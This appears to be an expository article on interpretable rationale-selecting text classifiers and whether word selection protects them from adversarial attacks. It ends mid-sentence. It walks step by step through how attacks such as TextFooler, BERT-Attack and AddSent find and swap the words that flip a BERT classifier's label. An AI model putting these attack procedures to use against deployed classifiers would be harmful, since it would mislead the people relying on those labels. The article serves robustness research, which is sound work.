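# Interpretable feature selection and adversarial robustness in neural text classification

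## Text classifiers, adversarial attacks and word selection

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of several fixed categories. It may sort news stories by topic, flag fake news, or label a film review positive or negative. Many classifiers are neural networks. It is hard to tell which parts of a text led to a neural network's label, and an attacker can often cause a wrong label by changing a few words.

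In interpretable feature selection, the model picks out a small part of the text and assigns the label from that part alone, so a person can see what the label is based on. Text classifiers also lack adversarial robustness, the ability to keep labelling texts correctly after someone has altered them to cause errors. Research on the two problems developed mostly separately. One suggested link is that a model which ignores most of a text should be hard to fool by changing the part it ignores.

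### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so to classify a film review such as "A slow start, but the film is funny and the cast is superb," it first replaces each word with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for "funny" is closer to the one for "amusing" than to the one for "carpet".

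An encoder then combines the word vectors into one vector for the whole review. A recurrent network processes the words in order, updates a running state after each one, and uses the final state to represent the text. BERT, a network that Google released in 2018, is a frequent target of the attacks described below. Each of its layers instead updates every word's vector using the vectors of all the other words, so "slow" has a different vector in "slow start" than in "slow cooker".

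The last component, the classification head, turns the text vector into one score per label and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) calls this kind of network a discriminative classifier, meaning that it estimates the probability of each label directly from the text. If the head gives 0.94 for positive and 0.06 for negative, the output is "positive". Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until the correct labels get high probabilities on thousands of labelled reviews, without specifying which words should matter.

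### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier errs although the correct label has not changed. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write this as two conditions on an original text X and its altered version X′:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here F is the classifier, Sim measures how close the two texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. The second condition is a proxy for whether a reader would still give the text its old label, which no program can determine with certainty.

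There are several ways to alter the review above while leaving it favourable:

| Edit | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| None | A slow start, but the film is funny and the cast is superb. |
| Insertion | A slow start, but the film is funny and the cast is superb. The tea looks horrible. |
| Substitution | A slow start, but the film is comical and the cast is terrific. |
| Character edit | A slow start, but the film is fnuny and the cast is supreb. |

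Chen, He and colleagues (2022) added the sentence about tea to favourable beer reviews in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*. It contains a strongly negative word but doesn't describe the beer (or here the film), so the correct label doesn't change. Insertion attacks like this one add text and leave the original words as they were. Substitution attacks replace words, usually with near-synonyms. Character edits introduce typos, and some researchers set them aside because a spell checker run before the classifier can undo many of them.

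Substitutions and insertions exploit opposite faults, which Jia and Liang (2017) call oversensitivity and overstability in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Substitutions exploit oversensitivity, where the model's output changes although the meaning has not, as when replacing "funny" with "comical" flips a label. Insertions exploit overstability, where the model treats two passages alike because they share words, although they differ in meaning. For example, a classifier may count "horrible" against the film when the word describes the tea. A defence against one kind of attack may therefore do little against the other.

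### How an attack chooses its words

Many later tests of robustness use TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues built, or something close to it. It works in the black-box setting, where the attacker cannot see inside the model but can submit any text and get back a label and its probability. The attack would run as follows on the example review, with invented probabilities.

1. **Delete each word in turn.** The full review gets 0.94 for positive. Without "funny" the figure is 0.61, and without "superb" it is 0.70. Without "slow" it rises to 0.97.
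2. **Rank the words by the fall in the true label's probability.** "Funny" comes first with a fall of 0.33 and "superb" second with 0.24. If a deletion flips the label by itself, the word's score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the", since replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
3. **Collect synonyms for the top word.** The program takes up to 50 nearest neighbours from a set of word vectors tuned for finding synonyms, and keeps those with the same part of speech.
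4. **Check the meaning.** It puts each candidate into the sentence, uses a separate network to turn the old and new sentences into vectors, and discards the candidate if the two vectors are too far apart.
5. **Query the model.** Suppose "humorous" gives 0.72 and "comical" 0.58. Neither flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "comical", which did more damage, and moves on to "superb".
6. **Stop when the label flips.** With "comical" already in place, "terrific" brings the probability down to 0.44 and the label becomes negative. Had several candidates flipped it, TextFooler would have taken the one closest in meaning to the original. If the list of words runs out first, the attack has failed.

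On a set of one-sentence film reviews, this procedure cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words, about three in a twenty-word review, and needed an average of 166 queries per review. When Jin and colleagues repeated the attack without the ranking, choosing the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the original drop came from finding the few words on which the prediction depends.

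They also asked people to label a mixture of original and altered reviews, this time from an attack on a recurrent network. The labels agreed for 92% of the reviews. That is high, but for roughly one altered review in twelve, the network's "error" may not have been an error.

PWWS and BERT-Attack also recur in this field. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It uses a dictionary database to find the most damaging synonym for each word, then orders the replacements by both the damage each synonym does and the importance of the word it replaces. One successful attack turned a positive film review negative by changing "funny" to "laughable", which many readers would say changes the meaning. BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *BERT-ATTACK*, ranks words by masking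 them instead of deleting them, and takes substitutes from BERT's predictions for each position. Because BERT readily predicts "bad" in place of "good", the attack needs an antonym filter on sentiment tasks.

Jia and Liang designed the AddSent attack for systems that answer questions about a paragraph. It adds a sentence to the paragraph without changing the existing text. To create the sentence, it alters the question, generates a false answer, and combines the two into a statement, which crowdworkers then correct. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution yields "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." AddSent tries several such sentences and keeps the one that reduces performance the most. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.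 A milder version, AddOneSent, picks one of the sentences at random without querying the system. Chen and colleagues adapted this version for classifiers.

### Measuring the damage

Four figures describe a classifier's performance with and without an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that it labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after the attacker alters them. The drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets a wrong label, usually counted only over texts that the model first labelled correctly, since the others are already mislabelled.

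The figures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose that each model labels 100 reviews:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 22% |
| Model B | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 13% |

Model B has half the drop and the lower attack success rate, but model A still gives more correct labels under attack because it started with higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues report a real case on a fact-checking task with sentences added to the input. SPECTRA, a word-selection approach that selected whole sentences on this task, fell from 84.0% to 76.5% accuracy, while a full-text model, which reads the whole input, fell from 90.7% to 77.9%. SPECTRA lost about five points less but was still less accurate under attack.

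Definitions also vary between papers. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the attack success rate. With the success rates in the table above, that formula would give 78 for model A and 87 for model B, which would reverse their order under attack.

Accuracy under attack is also hard to interpret without knowing the limits on the attacker. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) capped the number of synonyms, altered words and queries, and found that BERT was 19.1% accurate on news stories under TextFooler. Jin and colleagues had measured 12.5% on the same collection with looser limits. Some of the gap may come from differences between two separately trained copies of BERT, but a few points can decide which of two defences looks better.

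### A model that shows its evidence

The word-selecting design has its origin in a different concern. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, started from the observation that neural models had gained accuracy at the cost of transparency. In medicine, where a prediction may determine a treatment, people need to check what it rests on. Their answer was to make the evidence part of the computation. One network, the selector, chooses words from the text. A second, the predictor, receives only those words and produces the output. (They called the two parts the generator and the encoder.)

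The selector turns a text x into a mask z, a list with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. The predictor computes its label from z ⊙ x, the text with the dropped words blanked out. For the thirteen words of the example review, a sensible mask would have a 1 in the eighth and thirteenth places and a 0 elsewhere, so the predictor would receive only "funny" and "superb". The words that the selector keeps form the rationale.

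Lei and colleagues required a rationale to be short and to lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. They trained both parts of the model together on texts and their ratings, without examples of good rationales. The main test used beer reviews in which drinkers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For a five-star rating of a beer's appearance, the rationale should be a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

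When the selector kept about 14% of the words, 96.3% of the words it kept for appearance came from sentences annotators had marked as about appearance. A model that gave each word a weight instead of keeping or dropping it reached 80.6%, and an older method based on word pairs reached 38.3%. The experiments included no attacks, and robustness was not among the paper's aims.

The design is still in use, for instance in *MIL-BERT* (2026), a classifier for very long texts. It also allows a measure that does not apply to ordinary classifiers, the attack capture rate, which Chen and colleagues define as the share of the attacker's inserted text that the selector keeps. When the rate is zero, the predictor receives none of that text.

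### Faithful and plausible rationales

A rationale is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two properties is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but has little to do with the model's computation, the judge is worse off than with no explanation.

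Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets, including 2,000 film reviews, with human rationales, the words or sentences that annotators marked as evidence for a label. It measures plausibility by the overlap between a model's rationale and the human one. To test faithfulness, it removes the model's rationale from the text and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls, then checks whether the rationale alone is enough for the model to predict the same label. If a model labels the example review from "slow" and "start" because of some quirk in its training data, then "funny" and "superb" would be a plausible but unfaithful rationale for its output.

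In a model with a selector and a predictor, the predictor never receives the dropped words, but those words can still influence the label through the selector. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector could in effect choose a negative label because of the word "Iran", then pass on "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same label and looks like a reasonable rationale but hides the role of "Iran".

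A selector could also signal the label through its pattern of choices, say by keeping commas for one class and full stops for the other. To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess the model's output from the mask alone, without the words. On long film reviews, the network guessed correctly 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design, against 50% by chance. They note that this does not prove the predictor uses the signal.

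*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) takes the same point further, arguing that the selector is itself an opaque network, so its choices are as hard to explain as any other classifier's. Testing for faithfulness has not become routine since then, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open problem. The design guarantees only that the dropped words are missing from the predictor's input. The selector still reads all of them when deciding what to keep.

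## The argument that selecting words protects a classifier

The reasoning behind the design is easy to state: if a sentence never reaches the predictor, it cannot mislead the predictor. Chen and colleagues write that selection in effect "shields" the predictor from adversarial inputs. That image covers several assumptions, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Written out, the argument has four premises:

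1. The label depends only on the words that the selector keeps.
2. The attacker changes only words that the selector does not keep.
3. The change does not alter which words the selector keeps.
4. The kept words are enough to get the label right.

If premises 1 to 3 hold for a text, the predictor receives the same input before and after the attack, so the label cannot change. Under premise 4, that label is usually correct. Accuracy under attack would then equal clean accuracy, which would be close to that of a full-text model. Giving the attacker more time would not help, because no successful attack would exist.

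If premise 1 fails, information from dropped words still reaches the predictor. This can happen when an encoder mixes information across words or paragraphs before the mask removes any. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, selects paragraphs after such mixing and acknowledges that the kept ones probably carry some information from the rest. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) avoids this by training a separate predictor that receives only the extracted text.

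If premise 2 fails, the attacker edits the selected words themselves, and the argument no longer applies. The model is then an ordinary classifier of very short texts. Premise 2 usually fails for substitution attacks such as TextFooler. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes attackers in general as replacing critical words with synonyms. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) found that when an attack on Yelp reviews had changed no more than six words, over 80% of the changed words were among the 20 ranked most important by a gradient-based score, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a word's vector.

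If premise 3 fails, editing a dropped word changes which words the selector passes to the predictor. The attacker has then replaced the predictor's evidence without editing any of the words originally selected.

If premise 4 fails, the label is stable but often wrong. For example, a selector that drops every word gives every review the same label, so no edit can change the label, but it is right only half the time on a balanced collection. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020), which presents a defence against typos, calls the two competing goals stability and fidelity. Stability means that edited versions of a text look the same to the classifier, and fidelity means that different texts still look different. SPECTRA's lower clean accuracy on the fact-checking task is a shortfall in fidelity.

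### An exact version

The argument can be proved under narrow conditions. A word-wise mask is a function m that assigns each word in the vocabulary a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop), regardless of the text the word appears in. For a text x = (x₁, …, xₙ), it gives z = (m(x₁), …, m(xₙ)), and the predictor f computes the label from the masked text z ⊙ x.

**Claim.** Let x and x′ be two texts of n words, with masks z and z′. If m(xᵢ) = m(x′ᵢ) = 0 at every position i where the texts differ, then f(z ⊙ x) = f(z′ ⊙ x′).

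**Proof.** Take any position. If both texts have the same word there, m gives it the same value in both, so the masked texts have the same entry: either that word or a blank. If the words differ, m drops both, so both masked texts have a blank. The masked texts therefore agree at all n positions, and f gives the same label for the same input. ∎

The proof assumes almost nothing about the predictor, which can be as large and opaque as BERT. It also sets no limit on the number of edits. In a twenty-word review with five kept words, an attacker could replace the other fifteen without changing the prediction, provided that the selector drops the new words as well.

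But the proof also applies when a dropped word changes the sentence's meaning. If m drops "not", then "the cast is not superb" and "the cast is just superb" must get the same label. Only premise 4 rules out this guaranteed overstability.

The theorem requires a binary mask, so it does not cover the following two models as Chen and Ji run them. VMASK, from *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020), does tie each mask value to the word itself, and during training it draws a 0 or a 1 for each word. At test time, however, it multiplies the word's vector by the average mask value, which can be any number between 0 and 1. If "the" and "this" both have a value of 0.5, half the difference between their vectors remains. This value is realistic, because Chen and Ji (2022) explain in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*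 that their training pushes most irrelevant words towards 0.5 and only some towards 0.

The texts must also have equal length, because an inserted word shifts everything after it and adds a blank even if the selector drops it. If the predictor received only the kept words, without blanks between them, the same reasoning would also cover insertions, as long as the selector dropped every inserted word.

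### Contextual masks and "certification of exclusion"

Most selectors are contextual rather than word-wise. In the usual set-up, described in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), the selector takes the whole text as input and outputs the whole mask, so it may keep a word in one text and drop it in another. *The Explanation Game* (2020) makes a related distinction between static selection, which permanently discards features during training, and dynamic selection, in which the model selects features anew for each input.

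The proof assumes that a word keeps its mask value if the attacker doesn't change it. The proof fails for a contextual mask, because an unchanged word's mask value may depend on other words that the attacker did change.

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy model in which changing a word the model drops can still change the score. If a text contains "very good", the model keeps "very" and outputs a score of 1. If it contains "good" without "very" or "not", the model keeps "good" and outputs 0.8. If it doesn't contain "good", the model keeps nothing and outputs a neutral 0.5. Replacing "good" with "fine" in "The movie was very good" therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, even though the model drops "good" in the old text and "fine" in the new one, and the texts have equal length. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake, because the choice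 of "very" signals to the predictor that "good" came next.

In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues credit these models with "certification of exclusion", meaning that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) repeats the guarantee and relies on it to argue that the rationales are faithful. Yet the toy model's output depends on "good" even though that word is unselected. The guarantee covers only the predictor, because the selector still reads the full text, as in the equations of Yu and colleagues. An attacker submits texts to the whole model, so a guarantee about the predictor alone is too weak for security.

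In an extreme case of this dependence, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a selector to keep a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still named the digit with 96.0% accuracy. The selector can identify the digit itself and encode it in the position of the pixel it keeps, even though that pixel's brightness cannot reveal the digit.

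They also prove that this kind of training favours leaving out features that only determine which other features matter. In their medical example, the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The selector would keep the more useful scan and omit the troponin level. A word with that role in a text would be an excellent target for an attacker, since changing it would make the selector keep different words without the attacker editing any of them.

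Trained text models show the same instability under harmless edits. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* describes a test on one-sentence film reviews that replaced one word at a time with a synonym and counted only edits that left the predicted label unchanged. The selection still changed after 33.5% of these edits in one model and 22.6% in another. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes in selection were at words other than the edited one, often five or more words away. The count leaves out every edit that flipped a label, so it measures how often premise 3 fails but not how often the failure causes an error.

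Camburu and colleagues offer a partial check, which is to feed the kept words back into the model by themselves. They prove that if the selector keeps all of those words again, there was no handshake between the selector and the classifier on that text. The toy model keeps nothing when given only "very", so it fails the check. But the check only tests what happens when the dropped words are removed, whereas an attacker replaces them with chosen words.

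Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient reason. A set of features is a *baseline* sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same when fixed blanks replace everything else, a *probabilistic* one if it usually stays the same under random replacements, and a *robust* one if it stays the same under every replacement within some allowed range. Security against edits to dropped words requires the robust kind, which is also harder to find. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a standard class of neural networks, finding the smallest baseline set is NP-complete, and that the robust version belongs to a class of problems widely believed to be harder still.

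A model that reads the full text may have no short set of words that is enough to secure its label. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) searched for the smallest set of words that fixes a classifier's label under any small shift in the other words' vectors. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", that set was the entire review. If a binary mask instead decides word by word what the classifier sees, replacing a dropped word cannot change the label, as long as the mask also drops the replacement.

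Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) showed in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that for a selector's choices to reveal nothing about the label or the dropped features, the probability of keeping a given set of features must depend only on the values in that set. If a deterministic selector meets this condition, an attacker can write anything in the dropped positions without changing the mask. Word-wise masks don't meet it, because a filler word that becomes "horrible" goes from dropped to kept. Oosterhuis and colleagues found no existing method that meets the condition, and built one called SUWR. It selects features in rounds, looking only at those it has already selected, so it makes its first choice without seeing any of the input. In a review, where the most informative word could be anywhere, that choice would be close to a guess.

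### Three edits to one review

In the beer review "This beer pours a clear copper and looks marvellous", a binary word-wise mask might keep "marvellous" because it is a strong opinion word, but have learned to drop "resplendent" because that word was rare in the training data.

| Edit | Text | Words kept | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | This beer pours a clear copper and looks marvellous. | marvellous | 4 |
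| Filler word replaced | The beer pours a clear copper and looks marvellous. | marvellous | 1 |
| Sentence inserted | This beer pours a clear copper and looks marvellous. The tea looks horrible. | marvellous, horrible | 3 |
| Kept word replaced | This beer pours a clear copper and looks resplendent. | none | 2 |

Replacing "This" with "The" is the case the theorem covers. If the label changed anyway, some information about the dropped words must have reached the predictor, so the edit tests premise 1. With a contextual mask, it would also test premise 3.

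A word-wise mask fails on the sentence about tea because it treats a word the same way in every context. If it keeps "horrible" when the word describes the beer, it must also keep it when the word describes the tea, so the predictor receives "marvellous" and "horrible" with no sign of what either refers to. A contextual selector can use the word "tea" to leave out the whole sentence, as one does in an example from Chen and colleagues. However, the proof does not apply to a contextual selector, because it relies on the mask ignoring context.

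A fixed limit on the number of kept words adds a further difficulty because it makes any mask contextual. Even if each word's score depends on that word alone, whether the word is kept depends on the scores of the others. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested scores every word and keeps the top k. If k were 1 and "horrible" outscored "marvellous", the inserted sentence would displace the original evidence.

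The theorem does not cover replacing "marvellous" with "resplendent", because the selector kept the original word. After the swap, the predictor receives only blanks, so it outputs the label it gives an empty review. In a similar failure from Chen and Ji's 2022 paper, the selector keeps "fantastic" but drops its substitute "marvelous", and the model predicts the wrong label from the neutral word "movie". Even if the selector kept the rare synonym, the predictor might still assign the wrong label.

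### Counting the attacker's options

In theory, selecting words shrinks the attacker's search space. Suppose a review has 20 words and each has 10 acceptable substitutes. Counting the original word, each position has 11 choices, so there are 11²⁰ possible texts, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Real reviews allow far more. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports a median of 10³¹ combinations for IMDB film reviews and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. If a binary word-wise mask keeps five of the 20 words in the example, and drops the other fifteen along with all their substitutes, the predictor can receive at most 11⁵ = 161,051 different inputs.

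A model is robust on a review only if it labels every allowed version correctly, so an attacker needs only one version that the model mislabels. Having four quadrillion times fewer versions therefore doesn't make a selecting model safer by the same factor. If it mislabels even one of its 161,051 versions, it is not robust on that review, whereas a full-text model that labels all 6.7 × 10²⁰ of its versions correctly is.

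Taking options away from an attacker can never make a fixed classifier easier to attack. But selecting words also changes the classifier, and counting the attacker's options doesn't account for the possibility that each of the five selected words now has more influence on the decision.

Selecting fewer words can shorten an attacker's search. With ten candidate substitutes per word, trying every single-word substitution takes 200 queries over 20 words but only 50 over five. If the model displays its rationale, the attacker can already see which five words to try.

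The defender's more definite gain is the ability to check robustness. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack might find more errors. When the number of distinct inputs is small, the defender can test them all. Jones and colleagues did this for typos by giving each word, independently of its neighbours, a code that it shares with words it could be confused with. Averaged over six tasks, their best system classified 71.3% of inputs correctly in every allowed version. A spelling corrector placed in front of BERT reached 35.3% against a single heuristic attack, so its true figure could be lower.

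### Four meanings of "important"

The argument is often shortened to the claim that the model relies on the important words, so changes to unimportant ones cannot hurt it. The word "important" has at least four meanings here. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the sentence "The pizza was amazing" to separate two kinds of correlation, and the same sentence shows how these meanings differ.

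| Meaning | How to check | "pizza" | "amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive in the data | Compare the labels of texts with and without the word | Yes, if these reviewers like pizza | Yes |
| Influential on this model | Delete the word and watch the probability | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Marked by people | Ask annotators for the evidence | Probably not | Yes |
| Hard to change without changing the meaning | Look for a replacement that leaves the correct label alone | No | No: "wonderful" would do |

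Selectors learn to treat words as important when they help predict the label. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) describes the standard aim as choosing the words with the greatest mutual information with the label, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about the label across the training data.

Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can predict sentiment without expressing it. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. A selector that kept only the name of the food would let the predictor get 80% of the labels right. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" would flip the output, even though the writer's opinion of the meal was the same.

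A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it by itself. If "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it.

Human rationales would help with the word "pizza", since annotators are unlikely to mark it, but they don't help with synonyms. An annotator who marks "amazing" would have marked "wonderful" just as readily, but marking "amazing" doesn't ensure that a model will treat the two words alike. Attackers judge a word's importance by its influence on the model, and they can target the words that score high.

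The security argument depends on a strict version of the last meaning in the table. A word passes Eisenstein's causal test if some change to it would alter the label, as replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would. But premise 2 holds against a determined attacker only if every available change to a kept word would alter the correct label, so that no edit to it could count as an adversarial example. Few words in a review meet this condition. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, where it should change. A robust model has to pass both on the same word, keeping its output when "amazing" becomes "wonderful" and changing it when "amazing" becomes "greasy".

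Maximising mutual information doesn't train a selector to resist attack, because mutual information is an average over the training texts. If "resplendent" occurs in two reviews out of 20,000, a selector can drop it and barely lower that average, and any penalty on long rationales further favours dropping it. But an attacker picks words for the damage they do, however rare they are.

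## How a model learns which words to keep

Most training sets for text classifiers have labels but no rationales, so the selector has to learn from the labels alone. When a prediction is wrong, the selector may have dropped the evidence, or the predictor may have misclassified the words it received. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, but the predictor needs sensible selections to learn the task. Dai and Goebel (2026) call this a "chicken and egg" problem in *Learn from A Rationalist*.

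### A choice without a gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability the network assigns to the correct label shrinks. It then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters increased slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

This procedure doesn't work for a keep-or-drop choice. Suppose the selector keeps a word when its score is above zero, and "superb" has a score of −0.8. Raising the score to −0.79 leaves the mask value at 0, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. Training therefore doesn't raise the score, even if keeping "superb" would fix the prediction. Trying every mask is also impractical, since a thirteen-word review has 2¹³ = 8,192 masks and a 256-word review has about 10⁷⁷.

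Lei and colleagues avoided the problem in 2016 by sampling. Their selector gave each word a probability of being kept, and training drew masks at random and made those that led to a low loss more likely. This estimate of the gradient is right on average but very noisy, because a single loss value is used to judge every word in the mask. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), the noise grows in proportion to the number of values drawn. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) trained such a model five times on IMDB film reviews with different random seeds. Its F1 score, which here behaves much like accuracy, ranged from 0.72 to 0.88.

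### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Jang and colleagues replaced the random 0 or 1 with a random number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the selector's output. For a word with keep probability p, the calculation has three steps:

1. Draw two random numbers g₁ and g₀, each as −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. These follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
2. Compute a₁ = log p + g₁ for keeping the word and a₀ = log(1 − p) + g₀ for dropping it.
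3. Set the mask value to z = exp(a₁/τ) / (exp(a₁/τ) + exp(a₀/τ)).

A rule that kept the word whenever a₁ exceeded a₀ would keep it with probability p. Step 3 replaces that comparison with a softmax, and the temperature τ controls how soft it is. The randomness comes from g₁ and g₀, which don't depend on the selector, so training can compute how z changes with p.

Here are two draws for a word with p = 0.7:

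| u for keep, u for drop | a₁ | a₀ | Mask value at τ = 5 | Mask value at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | −0.27 | −0.53 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | −0.83 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.00001 |

At the high temperature, the predictor receives the word at about half strength for both draws, which poorly approximates keeping or dropping it. At the low temperature, the mask values are close to 1 and 0, but the gradients become erratic. If the word's score is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a small change in the score moves the mask value z by z(1 − z)/τ times that change. This factor is about 0.05 for both draws at τ = 5. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.63 for the first draw and 0.0001 for the second, so the size of the selector's gradient depends heavily on the draw.

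Training therefore usually starts at a high temperature and ends at a low one; Dai and Goebel lower it from 5 to 0.1. They also use a straight-through variant, which rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives the text but updates the selector with the gradient of the unrounded value. The predictor then trains on text with words completely removed, but the gradient is less accurate. When Jang and colleagues trained a model with 200 binary variables to generate handwritten digits, the soft version reached a test loss of 105.0, compared with 111.5 for straight-through and 112.2 for the older sampling method.

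The security argument depends more on the mask used at test time than on the one used in training. A hard mask value of 0 turns a word's vector into zeros, while a soft value of 0.3 shrinks the vector to 30% of its length but keeps its direction, so the predictor can in principle still identify the word.

### Variational word masks

VMASK, the method from Chen and Ji that multiplies each word's vector by a score, goes between the word vectors and the rest of an ordinary classifier. Its objective comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a good internal representation keeps what predicts the label and little else. In symbols, training should maximise

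I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

where X is the text, Z the masked text, Y the label and I mutual information. The number β sets how heavily to penalise information about the text. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so Chen and Ji derive a lower bound and maximise that instead:

E[log p(y | R ⊙ x)] + β · H(R | x)

R is a random mask drawn from the selector's probabilities. The first term is the average log-probability of the correct label over such masks, and it rewards keeping useful words. The second term is the mask's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the mask is and is highest when every word has a keep probability of 0.5. The entropy term appears because the bound penalises the selector for departing from a prior (a distribution fixed in advance), and the chosen prior gives every word an even chance of being kept.

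The selector is a single-layer network that takes one word's vector and outputs the probability of keeping that word. It has no access to the neighbouring words, so the mask is computed separately for each word. Training samples the mask values with Gumbel-softmax and updates the selector and the classifier together.

Chen and Ji added the mask to three kinds of network, including BERT, and tested them on seven classification tasks. Test accuracy rose in all 21 combinations, though in 13 of them by less than one percentage point. BERT's accuracy rose from 91.80% to 93.04% on IMDB reviews and from 92.25% to 92.26% on one-sentence film reviews.

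To measure interpretability, Chen and Ji used standard explanation tools to find the five most important words in each text, deleted them, and recorded the average drop in the probability of the predicted label. On the one-sentence reviews, using the tool LIME, the average drop for BERT grew from 35.89 to 46.87 points. The explanations had become better at locating the words the model used, although a larger drop can also mean that the model depended more on a few words. In a second test, they gave each model only the two highest-scoring words of a text. The two smaller networks still predicted the same label as they did from the full text about 80% of the time, even on IMDB reviews averaging 268 words. BERT needed more words, which Chen and Ji attributed to its use of wider context.

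### Weakened words are still there

The entropy term opens a gap between this method and the security argument. Take a single word and hold everything else fixed. Let a be the average gain in the log-probability of the correct label from keeping the word instead of dropping it. The part of the objective that depends on the word's keep probability p is then a·p + β·H(p), which is highest at

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a/β))

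A word that makes no difference has a = 0, so its best score is exactly 0.5. For the best score to fall to 0.05, keeping the word would have to do harm, with a at about −2.9β. The objective therefore trains the selector to remove only harmful words, not useless ones.

The trained scores fit this calculation. In a recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, the ten most frequent words all scored around 0.5, while sentiment words, including rare ones such as "funnest" and "craveable", scored above 0.8. Chen and Ji take this as evidence that the model is less likely to focus on irrelevant words. That is fair as a claim about emphasis, but premise 1 of the security argument requires the label to depend only on kept words, and a word with a score of 0.5 still reaches the classifier at half strength. If a long review has 200 such words and ten sentiment words at 0.9, their combined weights are 100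 and 9. The mask doesn't force the classifier to ignore the weakened words, though it may well have learned to ignore most of their input.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 wouldn't fix this cleanly, because the useless words score right at the rounding point, so tiny differences would decide which ones stayed. A higher cut-off would remove them all, and the mask would then meet the conditions of the theorem for word-wise masks, but the higher cut-off would also change the classifier. On the long IMDB reviews, keeping only the top two words changed about one prediction in five for the smaller networks, and the only stricter cut-off reported kept a single word.

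### The information-bottleneck selector

A lower prior and a hard cut at test time avoid this problem. Both are part of the selector that Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), introduced in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*. It mainly chooses whole sentences, and it minimises

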